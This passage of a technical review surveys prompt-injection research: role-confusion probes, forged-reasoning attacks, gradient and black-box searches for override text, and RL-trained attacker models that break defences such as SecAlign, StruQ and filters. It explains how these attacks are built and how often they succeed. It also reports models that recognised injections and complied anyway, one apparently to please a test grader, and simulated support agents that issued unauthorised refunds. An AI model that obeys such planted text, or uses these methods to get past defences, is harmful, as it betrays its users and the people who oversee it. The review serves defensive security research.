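The tags have some effect, since Userness fell in every model, but they don't fully determine which role a model perceives. If they did, Userness in the third column would be near zero and Toolness near 100%. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) also supports a limited effect. It changed only the role tag around a text and found that the tag affected whether models explicitly flagged an error.

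For the system role, position mattered more than style. In gpt-oss-20b, text near the start of the sequence had a Systemness close to 100% even without a tag, and the score fell later in the sequence. When Ye and colleagues inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens in, it scored only about 5%. They also tested 160 prompts in which the system message and the user gave conflicting instructions. The ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted whether the model would follow the user, with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for token count. AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

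### Forged reasoning

If writing style can substitute for a role tag, an attacker may gain the most by imitating the model's own reasoning, because a model usually acts on conclusions it has already reached. Ye and colleagues tested this with an attack they call CoT Forgery. A second language model writes a passage that imitates the target's reasoning and concludes that the request is allowed. The attacker adds the passage to a user message or a web page and submits it once, without revising it or accessing the target's weights.

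The first test sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, to six OpenAI models from 2025. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0–4% for bare requests and standard jailbreaks. With forged reasoning, it averaged about 60%, exceeding 80% on o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models and ranging from 17% to 52% on the three GPT-5 models. In the second test, an indirect injection, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone had an ASR of 0–2%, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it reached 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the ASR to 56–70%.

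The forged passages seem to have worked more because of their style than their arguments. When the researchers wrote versions in which permission depended on a plainly irrelevant fact about the user, these worked about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%). When a language model rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the imitated style, the average ASR fell from 61% to 10%, with a sharp drop on every model. The rewriting may have weakened some of the arguments, but this is unlikely to explain much of the drop, since absurd arguments had worked almost as well as plausible ones.

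Another test on gpt-oss-20b changed one feature of the style at a time. Normalising the sentence structure reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 61% to 26%, and replacing one two-word phrase reduced it from 61% to 42%. Changing the pronouns had little effect. The exact levels are doubtful, because the paper elsewhere reports an ASR above 80% for this model before any rewriting.

The attack is less effective on newer models. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), a later write-up by the same researchers, reports that the leading closed models can mostly resist it. These models seem to have learned to discount reasoning that doesn't sound like their own. If so, they still identify the source by style but require a closer match.

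### Predicting success before the reply

A probe needs only the model's hidden states on the input, so it can measure role confusion before the model generates any output. Ye and colleagues measured the CoTness of the forged passage in 626 attempts (the 313 forgeries and their rewritten versions), then grouped the attempts by score. The attack succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% in the group with the highest.

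This trend is weaker evidence than it appears. Forgeries in the imitated style averaged 79% CoTness and the rewritten ones 29%, so the low-CoTness groups must contain mostly rewritten passages, which had already proved less successful. Much of the trend could just be repeating that earlier result.

The second test is better because the command never changed. The researchers wrote 212 templates to put around a command to upload a secret file. Some templates said the text came from the user, some named another source, some imitated a different model's message format, and some had no role signal. The researchers ran 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b and measured Userness only on the command. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Templates that named the user as the source were 24% of the total but made up the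 entire top 5% by Userness.

A critic could reply that naming the user is just a better attack, and that Userness merely comes along with it. The researchers therefore fitted a model that includes both:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if the template names the user) − 0.64 (if it names a tool).

For a template that names the assistant, the formula gives a 17% chance of success at a Userness of 0.1 and a 70% chance at 0.5. Userness therefore predicts success even among templates that claim the same source. The claimed source also affects success at a given Userness, which suggests the probe doesn't capture everything that matters.

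The length of the imitation may matter too. The CoTness of a forged passage usually starts low and rises as the model reads more of it. Ye and colleagues suggest this could help explain why some very long jailbreaks work, but they did not test the idea.

They also propose using probes for detection. The application assigns each piece of text a role, so it could raise an alarm when the probe's output indicates a different one. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) has since rebuilt the probes on Qwen and Gemma models to test such a signal, though it describes this part as exploratory.

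### An informal test of 42 models

Dave Fisher, who runs a one-person company working on alignment, followed up the paper with a little over 5,000 injection attempts on 42 models and posted the results on LessWrong, a discussion forum. He had no access to the models' hidden states and measured only their behavior.

Fisher's results for Claude Opus 5 show that a message's label affects whether the model follows an injected instruction, but that imitation markers can weaken this protection. The model followed the instruction in none of six trials when it arrived as a tool result, and in all six when the same text arrived as a real user message. Fisher then put the text back in the tool result and added markers imitating the end of the tool's message and the start of a user's. The model complied in a third of trials with generic markers, and in about 83% with markers based on another model's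 format. Without the markers, the same wording still failed every time.

Other findings fit role confusion less well. Across models, a polite instruction to add something to the answer succeeded in 85 of 96 trials. An equally polite instruction to replace the answer succeeded in 33 of 96, and an aggressive version in 37. Tone hardly mattered, but instructions succeeded far more often when the model could obey them and still do the user's task. Confusion about the source doesn't readily explain the gap between the two polite instructions, because both arrived through the same channel in the same tone.

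Qwen3.5's reasoning correctly identified the text as a prompt injection in 62 of 86 trials, but the model still complied in 39 of those. Fisher found that it was reasoning about what the person grading the test wanted to see. The injection asked for an obviously artificial string, which revealed that this was a test. Another model, MiniMax-M3, identified the injection in 81 of 87 trials and complied in only five.

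The most serious result came from a simulated support agent that could issue refunds. Text in a customer's ticket asked for $500, and 12 of 16 large models issued the refund at least once, with 34 refunds in 144 trials. Model size did not predict resistance. A model with 675 billion parameters failed 80 of 90 trials, while one with 4 billion resisted all 90.

These numbers are uncertain because Fisher ran only six trials for each model and condition. A model that complies 39% of the time would still comply in none of six trials about one time in twenty. Fisher also found four bugs in his scoring or design, each of which had affected an important figure, and corrected them by rescoring the saved replies. The pooled comparisons are more reliable than the results for single models, though the recognisable test string could have affected both.

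### What a transformer could compute

Roger Dearnaley argues that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, should easily distinguish trusted from untrusted text if reserved tokens, which outsiders can't insert, mark where the trusted prompt ends and where the untrusted input begins and ends. The model then only has to detect which side of each marker a token is on. Dearnaley reports an expert's estimate that a circuit of two neurons is enough to do this for one marker, and he assumes that two or three neurons could detect whether a token lies between two markers.

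A transformer needs only a simple mechanism to tell whether a token comes before or after the marker. Attention lets each position draw information from earlier positions, so one part of the network can look back for the marker. Only tokens after the marker will find it, whatever the style of the text. Dearnaley thinks it very likely that a model would learn such circuits if developers trained it to obey only the trusted prompt.

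But he would not rely on them for security. The signal becomes available only after the second or third layer, and it is accurate only if training has produced the circuit exactly and nothing disturbs it later. Even if a model gets 99.99% of inputs right, an attacker can search for the ones it gets wrong.

Dearnaley's preferred design has separate encoders for the trusted prompt and the untrusted input, and a decoder that reads each through its own set of attention heads. Training would then reward the model for obeying instructions that arrive through the first set and penalize it for obeying those that arrive through the second. A less demanding option is to reserve one of the numbers in each token's embedding for its source, much as Wu and colleagues' segment labels do. The model could also carry the label through every layer as a number that it can read but not overwrite. Dearnaley accepts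 that even this would guarantee only that the label is available, not that the model obeys it.

### Knowing the source and obeying anyway

Ye and colleagues claim that the role boundary "does not exist in latent space" (the model's hidden states), which seems stronger than their evidence supports. They could identify with probes which tags surrounded a neutral passage, so the hidden states for that passage must have contained some information about the tags. We would expect this if Dearnaley were right about the circuits.

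A made-up example shows how the two findings fit together. Suppose a tool label lowers the log-odds that a text came from the user by 2, and user-like wording raises them by 4. A neutral passage under the tool label has log-odds of −2, or a 12% probability of coming from the user. A user-like command under the same label has log-odds of +2, or 88%. The model identifies the label correctly in both cases, but gives the wording more weight. To make the label decisive, training would have to give it more weight than any possible wording, and an attacker can keep looking for stronger wording.

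Training may produce this weighting because tags and style nearly always agree in ordinary conversations. A model can then predict well from either, and nothing teaches it which to use when they disagree. Models also relied on style before they had role tags, when people got answers by writing the prompt as a dialogue, a format the model had learned from its training text. Training on planted instructions, as in StruQ, adds examples where tags and style conflict, but only for the kinds of wording it includes.

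Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, provide separate evidence that a model can represent a distinction without acting on it. They define a command's role as whether it is an instruction to carry out or material to process, regardless of its message tag. They wrote pairs of user messages containing the same command, once as a request to execute and once as a note to summarise. They also varied whether the command was in quotation marks, so that quotation marks went with one role in training and the other in testing. Their probe still told the two roles apart with an AUC of about 0.92 on both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier using only surface features such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.51.

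They then changed the hidden states to see when this information affected behaviour. They took 100 pairs of requests, one calling for a weather tool and one for a calculator, and copied part of the hidden state from one run of Qwen into the other. This part lay along the direction that separates instructions from data. Copying it at layers 8 to 16 never changed the choice of tool. At layers 18 to 22 it changed the choice in 82–98% of cases, while copying everything else changed it in only 4–7%. A probe could read the role before layer 18, where editing it began to affect the choice.

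The two requests in each pair had the same role but needed different tools, so the experiment locates where the model is sensitive to this direction but doesn't reproduce a case where it misjudges the source. The models are also small by current standards. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a high probe score as proof that a defence works. An attacker can leave the model's representation of the source intact and interfere with how the model uses it, for instance by drawing its attention away from the trusted text.

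The most direct test would be to train a probe to recover the true tag from text whose style contradicts it, but nobody in this dispute has reported doing so yet. If the probe succeeded, the models would have the information but give it too little weight, and developers could focus on changing that weight. If it failed, a permanent source label like Dearnaley's would supply information the models lack.

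## Searching for an override with access to the weights

An attacker who has a model's weights can measure how close each candidate injection comes to working. They run a private copy of the model on the victim's prompt, check the probability of the reply they want, then change a token and run it again.

### Turning an override into a number

Pandya and colleagues treat the attack as an optimisation problem. Let *x* be the whole input, in which the attacker may choose *n* of the tokens, and let *y*₁ … *y_m* be the tokens of the reply the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the *n* tokens that make this reply most probable. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of the whole reply is a product with one factor per token. Products of many small numbers are awkward to compute, so the search minimises the negative logarithm instead:

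L(*x*) = −Σ log P(*y_j* | *x*, *y*₁ … *y_{j−1}*).

This quantity is called the loss. Suppose the target has two tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.001 and 0.9. The loss is 6.9 + 0.1 = 7.0. If a new token in the injection raises the first probability to 0.01, the loss falls to 4.7 and the attack becomes ten times more likely to work. The model would still produce the target in fewer than one run in a hundred, so a test that recorded only success or failure would probably miss the progress that the loss measures. At a loss of 0.7, the model produces the target about half the time.

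The target reply is only a stand-in for what the attacker wants. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this loss for jailbreaks. Their target was an opening sentence that agrees to the request, since many different harmful answers would have satisfied the attacker and a model that has begun by agreeing tends to continue. They avoided targeting the first word alone because a suffix could make that word likely just by changing the subject.

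Choosing a target is harder with agents, because the attacker wants an action rather than a sentence. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr compared two targets on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The first was the exact tool call, which is long and fails if a single bracket is wrong, and the second was a plain sentence announcing the action. Targeting the sentence led to the right action in about 13% of trials, compared with about 5% for the exact call.

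### Why a local search can succeed

An attacker choosing 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 100,000²⁵ = 10¹²⁵ possible sequences, or about 2⁴¹⁵. (Pandya and colleagues give 2⁴⁵⁰, which is too high by a factor of about 29 billion, but the error doesn't affect their argument.) A machine that tested a billion sequences per second would need 10¹¹⁶ seconds to try them all, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

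The attacker doesn't need the best sequence, though, only one that makes the target likely enough. The loss also lets them improve a sequence gradually. A combination lock with 25 dials and 100,000 settings on each shows why this helps. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, a thief may need 10¹²⁵ attempts. If the lock clicks whenever a dial is in the right place, the thief can set the dials one at a time, in at most 2.5 million attempts.

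The loss is an imperfect guide for the search because the best token for one position depends on the tokens in the others. The search can reach a sequence that no single substitution improves, even though much better sequences exist. Starting again from different tokens may then help more than continuing.

Some search is necessary because random tokens rarely work. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) included a control in which each harmful request got one random suffix instead of a searched one. The paper concludes that adding an arbitrary suffix does not explain why the searched ones succeed.

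### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou and colleagues introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the search that the StruQ and SecAlign teams later used to test their defences. GCG changes one token per round. It uses the weights to compute a gradient, which estimates how the loss would change if any other token in the vocabulary took a given position. From these estimates, it makes a shortlist of replacements for every position. It then draws a random sample of substitutions from the shortlists, runs the model on each to find its true loss, and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

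With Pandya and colleagues' settings, GCG shortlists 256 tokens for each of 20 positions, which gives 5,120 possible substitutions, and tests 512 of them per round. After 500 rounds it has tested 256,000 sequences. Testing every possible one-token substitution would take about 2 million runs per round. GCG moves to the best of the 512 even if that raises the loss, and at the end it returns the best sequence from any round.

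An older method, AutoPrompt, differed from GCG mainly in that it picked one position in advance and tested substitutions only there. This had a large effect on Vicuna, an open model of the time, which Zou and colleagues got to produce an exact target string in 88% of cases with GCG and 25% with AutoPrompt. Two methods that search over continuous numbers and then convert them to tokens never succeeded.

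### Do the gradients help?

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to an input, but replacing one token with another is a large change. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tested adaptive attacks on many defences, calls gradient-based token search brittle for a similar reason.

Pandya and colleagues checked whether the gradients contributed anything. They ran GCG on 50 requests, then ran it again with shortlists of random tokens in place of the ones the gradient recommended. They kept everything else the same, including the starting tokens and the exact test of 512 substitutions per round. They then subtracted the random version's best loss from the guided version's, so a negative difference would favour the gradients. The average difference was close to zero, at 0.7 with the least averaging over repeated runs and −0.2 with the most. The standard deviation across requests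 fell from 8.4 to 2.5 as they averaged more runs, so a large gap in a single run was mostly luck.

Hofer and colleagues found the same in agents. On two groups of tasks, attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded about 33% of the time with random shortlists and about 25% of the time with gradient-based ones.

*Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI coding agents wrote new search algorithms, provides evidence for the opposite conclusion. It first compared 33 existing algorithms, with equal amounts of computation, on making a model output ten random tokens. GCG reached an average loss of 4.4 across five models, while the four methods that use no gradients ended between 10.5 and 15.7. Those four also differ from GCG in other ways, whereas Pandya and colleagues changed only the shortlist. Ten random tokens are also a much harder target than the single word Pandya and colleagues used, and gradients may matter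 more for harder targets.

Even if the gradients are useless for an easy target, an attacker with the weights can still compute the exact loss for each random substitution. This makes small improvements detectable long before the attack first succeeds.

### More tokens against SecAlign and StruQ

Because the gradients of the usual loss were a poor guide, Pandya and colleagues tried a different loss. Their method, ASTRA, first runs 350 rounds of search for tokens that draw the model's attention to the attacker's instruction and away from everything else, then runs 150 rounds of ordinary GCG.

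They tested both methods on SecAlign versions of two small models. The attacker's handwritten instruction, called the payload, told the model to print one harmless word, and the attack succeeded if the reply began with that word. The searched tokens went around the payload. Each cell in the table is the ASR over the same 40 requests:

| Searched tokens | Before payload | After payload | Llama-3-8B, GCG | Llama-3-8B, ASTRA | Mistral-7B, GCG | Mistral-7B, ASTRA |
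|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 5 | 20 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 15 | 20 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

StruQ was less resistant. With 20 tokens after the payload, GCG succeeded in 23 of 40 cases on Llama-3 and 28 of 40 on Mistral. ASTRA then succeeded in 8 of the 17 remaining cases on Llama-3 and 10 of the 12 on Mistral, so at least one of the two methods worked in 77.5% of cases on Llama-3 and 95% on Mistral.

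These results show that SecAlign is less effective against attacks of this kind than first reported. The SecAlign paper reported attack success rates of 8% on Llama-3 and 1% on Mistral, but GCG alone reached 12.5% and 32.5% in Pandya and colleagues' tests. Both teams allowed 20 searched tokens, so injection length can't explain the gap.

Published results for GCG often vary widely. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists five published success rates for it on one model, Llama-2-7B, and one benchmark. They range from 23.7% to 88%, which the paper attributes to the randomness of the method. A low success rate in a single paper may therefore mean that the defence is strong, or that the search was unlucky or badly tuned.

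### Length or placement?

Success rose with the number of tokens in every column, but some of the increases are tiny. Going from 25 to 30 tokens added one broken case out of 40 in each column. ASTRA's total gain on Mistral, from 75% to 82.5%, is three cases. GCG's gain on Llama-3 is more convincing. It broke 5 cases with 20 tokens and 18 with 35, and the 95% confidence intervals for those rates, roughly 5–26% and 31–60%, don't overlap.

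A more serious problem is that length and placement changed together. The 20-token attacks put all their tokens after the payload, and longer attacks put every extra token before it. Most of the improvement came when the attacker first had tokens on both sides. On Llama-3, ASTRA broke 15 more cases with the first five tokens added before the payload, and only six more with the next ten. GCG followed the same pattern on both models.

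Hofer and colleagues tested placement with a fixed total of 30 tokens on Qwen3-4B. The ASR was about 3% with all the tokens after the payload, 8% with all before it, and 14% with 15 on each side. Placement alone changed the success rate almost fivefold, so it could account for much of the jump between 20 and 25 tokens in Pandya and colleagues' table, although they used a different model and an easier task. Placement is less likely to explain the smaller rise from 25 to 35, where the attacker already had tokens on both sides. A test with 20, 25, 30 and 35 tokens all after the payload would have isolated the effect of length.

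Other features of the experiment limit how far the numbers apply:

- Pandya and colleagues drew 50 requests and dropped ten that their hardware couldn't handle. ASTRA's memory use grows with the square of the input length, so the dropped requests were probably the longest.
- Both methods got the same number of rounds, but ASTRA's took about twice as long. An attacker limited by time could have given GCG about twice as many rounds.
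- The attacker knew the full prompt, including the user's request. Someone who plants text on a web page usually won't know it.
- One word is an easy target. An attacker who wants to steal data from a conversation can't write down the target reply in advance, and Pandya and colleagues left that case to later work.

Hofer and colleagues partly addressed the need to know the prompt by searching for one set of 30 tokens that would work across 18 combinations of user task and attacker goal. On Qwen3-4B, the shared tokens had an attack success rate of 24.1% over the full set of 80 combinations, compared with 23.0% for tokens searched separately for each one. The shared tokens worked less well on tasks not used in the search, and finding them took about 22 hours on one GPU instead of an hour and a half.

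### Judging a defence by its curve

Pandya and colleagues' advice about testing still applies despite most of these objections. A defence's developer chooses a budget, such as 20 tokens, and reports the ASR at that budget, but an attacker isn't bound by it. Pandya and colleagues propose that developers report the ASR over a range of budgets. If a defence is strong, the ASR should rise only a little when the budget rises a lot. They also want tests to use several random starting points, since one unlucky start can make a defence look safe.

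Few developers test this way. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 14 of 37 works use automated optimisation to find attacks, but that defences and benchmarks still rely mainly on handwritten templates.

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defends a model by training 18,432 numbers that control how much each part of its attention draws on untrusted text. The attacks, limited to 120 tokens, targeted GPT-OSS-20B undefended, with SecAlign's training, and with the new defence. The paper plots the ASR against the attacker's computation, up to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per case. A modern data-centre chip can perform about 10¹⁵ of these per second at its peak, so even the largest budget amounts to minutes of work.

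On tasks from AgentDojo, the attack reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 50% after about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations against both the undefended model and the SecAlign version, and after about 6 × 10¹⁶ against the new defence. On InjecAgent, the corresponding figures were roughly 0.9 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁶. SecAlign's training had greatly reduced the success of fixed attacks but barely increased the computation this one needed. The new defence required about three times as much computation, which a determined attacker could still carry out.

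The comparison is, if anything, unfair to the new defence, because Shilov and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol spend 50 rounds improving the attack against it and did not do the same for the other two versions. On InjecAgent, testing only at a budget of 10¹⁶ operations would have made the new defence look much stronger than the full curve does.

Pandya and colleagues varied the injection length but kept the number of rounds at 500, so longer injections meant a much larger space to search with the same effort. Shilov and colleagues fixed the length and varied the effort. A defence that withstands longer injections could fail against more search effort, or the reverse, and neither study tested both.

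### Larger and newer models

Pandya and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which were small models even then. Hofer and colleagues' results suggest that searched tokens are less dangerous to larger and newer models, but the team ran GCG directly on only two models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, each with 4 billion parameters. They tested the larger models by transfer, reusing the tokens found on Qwen3-4B without searching again.

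The transfer test covered 20 combinations of tasks on which the tokens had worked at least once against Qwen3-4B:

| Model | ASR, tokens for one task | ASR, tokens for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (searched directly) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

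About half as many attacks still worked on a Qwen model almost 60 times larger. The tokens were nearly useless outside the Qwen family. Shared training seems to matter more than size, so someone attacking a closed model gains little from searching on an unrelated open one. But the table doesn't measure what an attacker could do with the larger models' weights, because that attacker would search on those models directly.

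Some researchers have run GCG directly on larger models, though for jailbreaks rather than injections. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), the ASR was 62.6% on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 39.9% on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) compared sizes within one family, Gemma 3, using a faster variant of GCG. Success rates were lower on larger models and negligible at 12 billion parameters, so the researchers didn't test the 27-billion-parameter version.

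This kind of search can also succeed against large models. The coding agents in *Claudini* developed their algorithms on models of about 7 billion parameters, mostly by combining and tuning published methods. The researchers then ran the best of them against Meta-SecAlign-70B. With only 20 searched tokens, the new algorithms made the model print the attacker's word in all 50 test cases. The best existing method, carefully tuned, succeeded in 82% of cases, and Meta-SecAlign's own developers had measured a 47.1% success rate with GCG.

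The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign resisted slightly better than the larger model, with a highest ASR of 92%, so size gave no protection here. The search on the larger model got ten times as much computation, but each run of that model also takes about nine times as much, so the two searches tested a similar number of sequences.

GPT-OSS-20B also appears in both the earlier and later tests. GCG jailbreaks worked on it 4.0% of the time in 2025. A year later, a newer algorithm with a longer suffix succeeded in half of Shilov and colleagues' injection cases against the undefended model, well before the computing budget ran out. The tasks differ, and an injection that asks for an ordinary action doesn't have to overcome the model's safety training. Still, larger models probably seemed robust in the earlier tests partly because of GCG's limits.

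## Searching for an override without the weights

Companies usually offer their strongest models only through a website or an API, so an attacker can't compute the loss that guides a white-box search. They can still submit an injection, watch what the system does and write a better one. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes a loop: propose candidates, score them by how the target behaves, select the most promising, and update whatever produces the next batch. Gradient search follows the same loop, but black-box methods write their candidates as ordinary text.

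### Rewriting earlier candidates

In the simplest version, a language model called the mutator reads some past attempts and their feedback, then writes a new one. A second model, the critic, gives each attempt a score and written comments. A database keeps the best attempts, and the software shows several of them to the mutator in the next round, without changing either model's weights.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper with many authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used this method on eight of the 12 defences it tested. On the other four it used reinforcement learning (RL), which also updates the attacking model's weights. For each test case, the RL attacker ran 32 separate sessions and revised its text over five rounds in each, or 160 attempts in total.

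| Defence | How it works | Attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | delimiters and a warning | rewriting | over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the data | rewriting | over 95% |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | protective text found by search | RL | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | training on attacks | RL | 100% |
| StruQ | training on attacks | RL | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | training on attacks | rewriting | 96% |
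| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | filters | rewriting | over 90% |
| PIGuard | filter | rewriting | 71% |
| DataSentinel | planted test instruction | RL | evaded in every case |
| MELON | compares two runs | rewriting | 76% |

Most of these defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero. For Meta-SecAlign, the reported rate was 2% on AgentDojo, where rewriting reached 96%. The benchmarks and attacks differ, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. The researchers also deliberately allowed a lot of computation, arguing that a defence isn't secure if a day on a cluster of GPUs can break it, so the results don't show that the attacks took little computation.

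MELON is a defence that runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. The search reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 76% without information about how MELON works. When the mutator had this information, it wrote text that made the model act differently in the two runs, and the ASR rose to 95%.

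People still did better than the automated search. In a public competition, more than 500 contestants together broke all 40 challenges. On a subset where the researchers could compare the two, the search succeeded in 69% of cases and the contestants as a group succeeded in all of them.

### Diagnosing a failure before revising

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a diagnosis to the loop. Its optimiser, a language model, starts from injections in the published literature, which it keeps on a leaderboard with their scores. In each round it analyses why the candidates scored as they did and what kind of defence is probably active, then uses that diagnosis to write one new injection. If recent rounds have brought no improvement, the software makes it change strategy. After a small, fixed number of rounds, the search returns the best new candidate.

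The attacker sees only how many times the injection worked, not the agent's replies, its reasoning or the name of its defence. In Ma and colleagues' example, an injection redirects payments, and the attacker can count the payments that arrive but not the failures. The same planted text also has to work for several user requests that the attacker doesn't know in advance.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences and five target models. On an agent using GPT-4o-mini, five of the defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero. AutoDojo got injections past all of these except Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may call according to the user's request. PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack, but AutoDojo raised the attack success rate against it to 28.0%.

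Attacks also succeeded much more often when the user didn't specify which action to take, for instance by asking the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contains. The agent then has no clear task to check the injected one against.

### What a finer score is worth

PIGuard held up much better against AutoDojo (28.0%) than against the rewriting attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* (71%). The tests differed in agents, budgets and feedback. The rewriting attacker received the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. If a filter blocks everything it rates above 0.5, candidates rated 0.98 and 0.55 both fail. Only an attacker who sees the scores can tell that the second is closer to passing and revise that one.

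Partial credit helps in the same way. Kurakin and colleagues give a candidate 0.4 points if the model calls the right tool and divide the other 0.6 among the call's arguments, so the attacker can recognise a partly successful candidate and build on it.

AutoDojo turns pass-or-fail results into a finer score by counting an injection's successes over several user requests. Suppose one injection works for 60% of requests and another for 20%. With a single test of each, the better one scores higher only 48% of the time, mostly because both often fail. With ten tests of each, it scores higher about 96% of the time. The extra tests use more queries, but they make the search less likely to build on an injection that succeeded by chance.

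### Training a model to attack

An attacker who relies on rewriting has to search again for every new goal. Reinforcement learning moves that effort into training, so that the attacking model writes good injections on its first attempt.

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with a recipe they call RL-Hammer. The model receives a goal, such as unlocking the user's front door, and writes eight injections. Each scores 1 if the target makes the right tool call with the right parameters, and 0 otherwise. The training then computes an advantage for each injection:

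advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes injections with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight injections works, its advantage is about 2.6 and the other seven each get about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

Strong targets caused this problem. The basic method reached an attack success rate of about 60% against undefended Llama but stayed near zero against defended models. Training on an easy target first didn't help, because the attacker became too specialised. Wen and colleagues therefore trained the attacker on an easy and a robust target at the same time, and gave it part of the reward for breaking only one of them. Techniques it discovered on the easy model sometimes worked on the robust one, which gave it some successes there to learn from.

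Training used 310 goals, with eight injections per goal and 40 passes through the data, for a total of 99,200 injections, each tested on both targets. On 100 new goals from InjecAgent, the trained attacker's attack success rate was 98% against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5, up from 0% against both before training. Wen and colleagues claim at least 80% on every target, but they report 72% for GPT-5 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.

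The trained attacker often settled on one wrapper that it put around any goal. Wen and colleagues note that someone could reuse this wrapper without the attacker model. The wrapper is close to the reusable function in Becker's definition, although it makes the target carry out a chosen task and needn't erase the target's instructions.

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) also addresses the lack of feedback. Its system, AutoInject, learns a reward from comparisons between candidates. Methods borrowed from jailbreaking reward any sign that the target is becoming more compliant, but a compliant model may still call the wrong tool. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, AutoInject had an attack success rate of 21.88%, while fixed templates failed completely. An RL-Hammer attacker trained on the smaller Meta-SecAlign model reached 99% against the same target. But AutoInject assumes far fewer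 queries and much less access to the target's environment and the attack tasks, so the gap doesn't show that its learning method is worse.

### When every attempt fails

By 2026, these methods could no longer get a first success against the newest models. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained RL-Hammer directly against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, but it never succeeded on their benchmark, AgentDyn. *PISmith* (2026), which was designed to learn from rare successes and had reached 95% against the older GPT-5-nano, never succeeded there either.

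The reason follows from how the training works. If *s* is the chance that one injection succeeds, a group of *K* injections contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − (1 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*.

With groups of eight, this is 57% when *s* is one in ten and 0.8% when *s* is one in a thousand. When *s* is practically zero, the attacker learns nothing from any group.

Yin and colleagues solved this by training a 4-billion-parameter attacker against increasingly robust targets: GPT-5-nano, then GPT-5.6-Luna, then GPT-5.6-Terra. Before each step, they checked that the attacker already succeeded occasionally against the next target. The final attacker broke 93.8% of cases on Luna and 45.0% on Terra within ten attempts.

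The results depended heavily on the choice of steps. Skipping Luna reduced the result on Terra from 45.0% to 1.6%. Starting with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano reduced the result on Luna from 87.5% to 1.4% after two steps. If a tester trains directly against a new model and gets 0%, the cause may therefore be the lack of a starting point rather than the model's resistance.

### Transfer between models

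Wen and colleagues tested each trained attacker on models it had not attacked in training. These are some of the results, with the model's own attacker on the diagonal:

| Attacker trained against | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 1% | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 63% | 72% | 18% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 92% | 10% |
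| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26% | 0% | 24% | 77% |

The attackers' average success rate was about 85% against the models they were trained on and 26% against other models. Every attacker had some success against GPT-4o, but only the one trained on GPT-5 could break GPT-5.

Yin and colleagues found that their Terra attacker transferred more widely. Without further training, and allowed ten attempts, it broke from 21.8% of cases on Gemini 3.6 Flash to 95.4% on a DeepSeek model across six new targets, with 47.3% on GPT-6-Luna. With one attempt, it averaged about 28% across the six models, close to the 26% for RL-Hammer, though on newer targets and a different benchmark.

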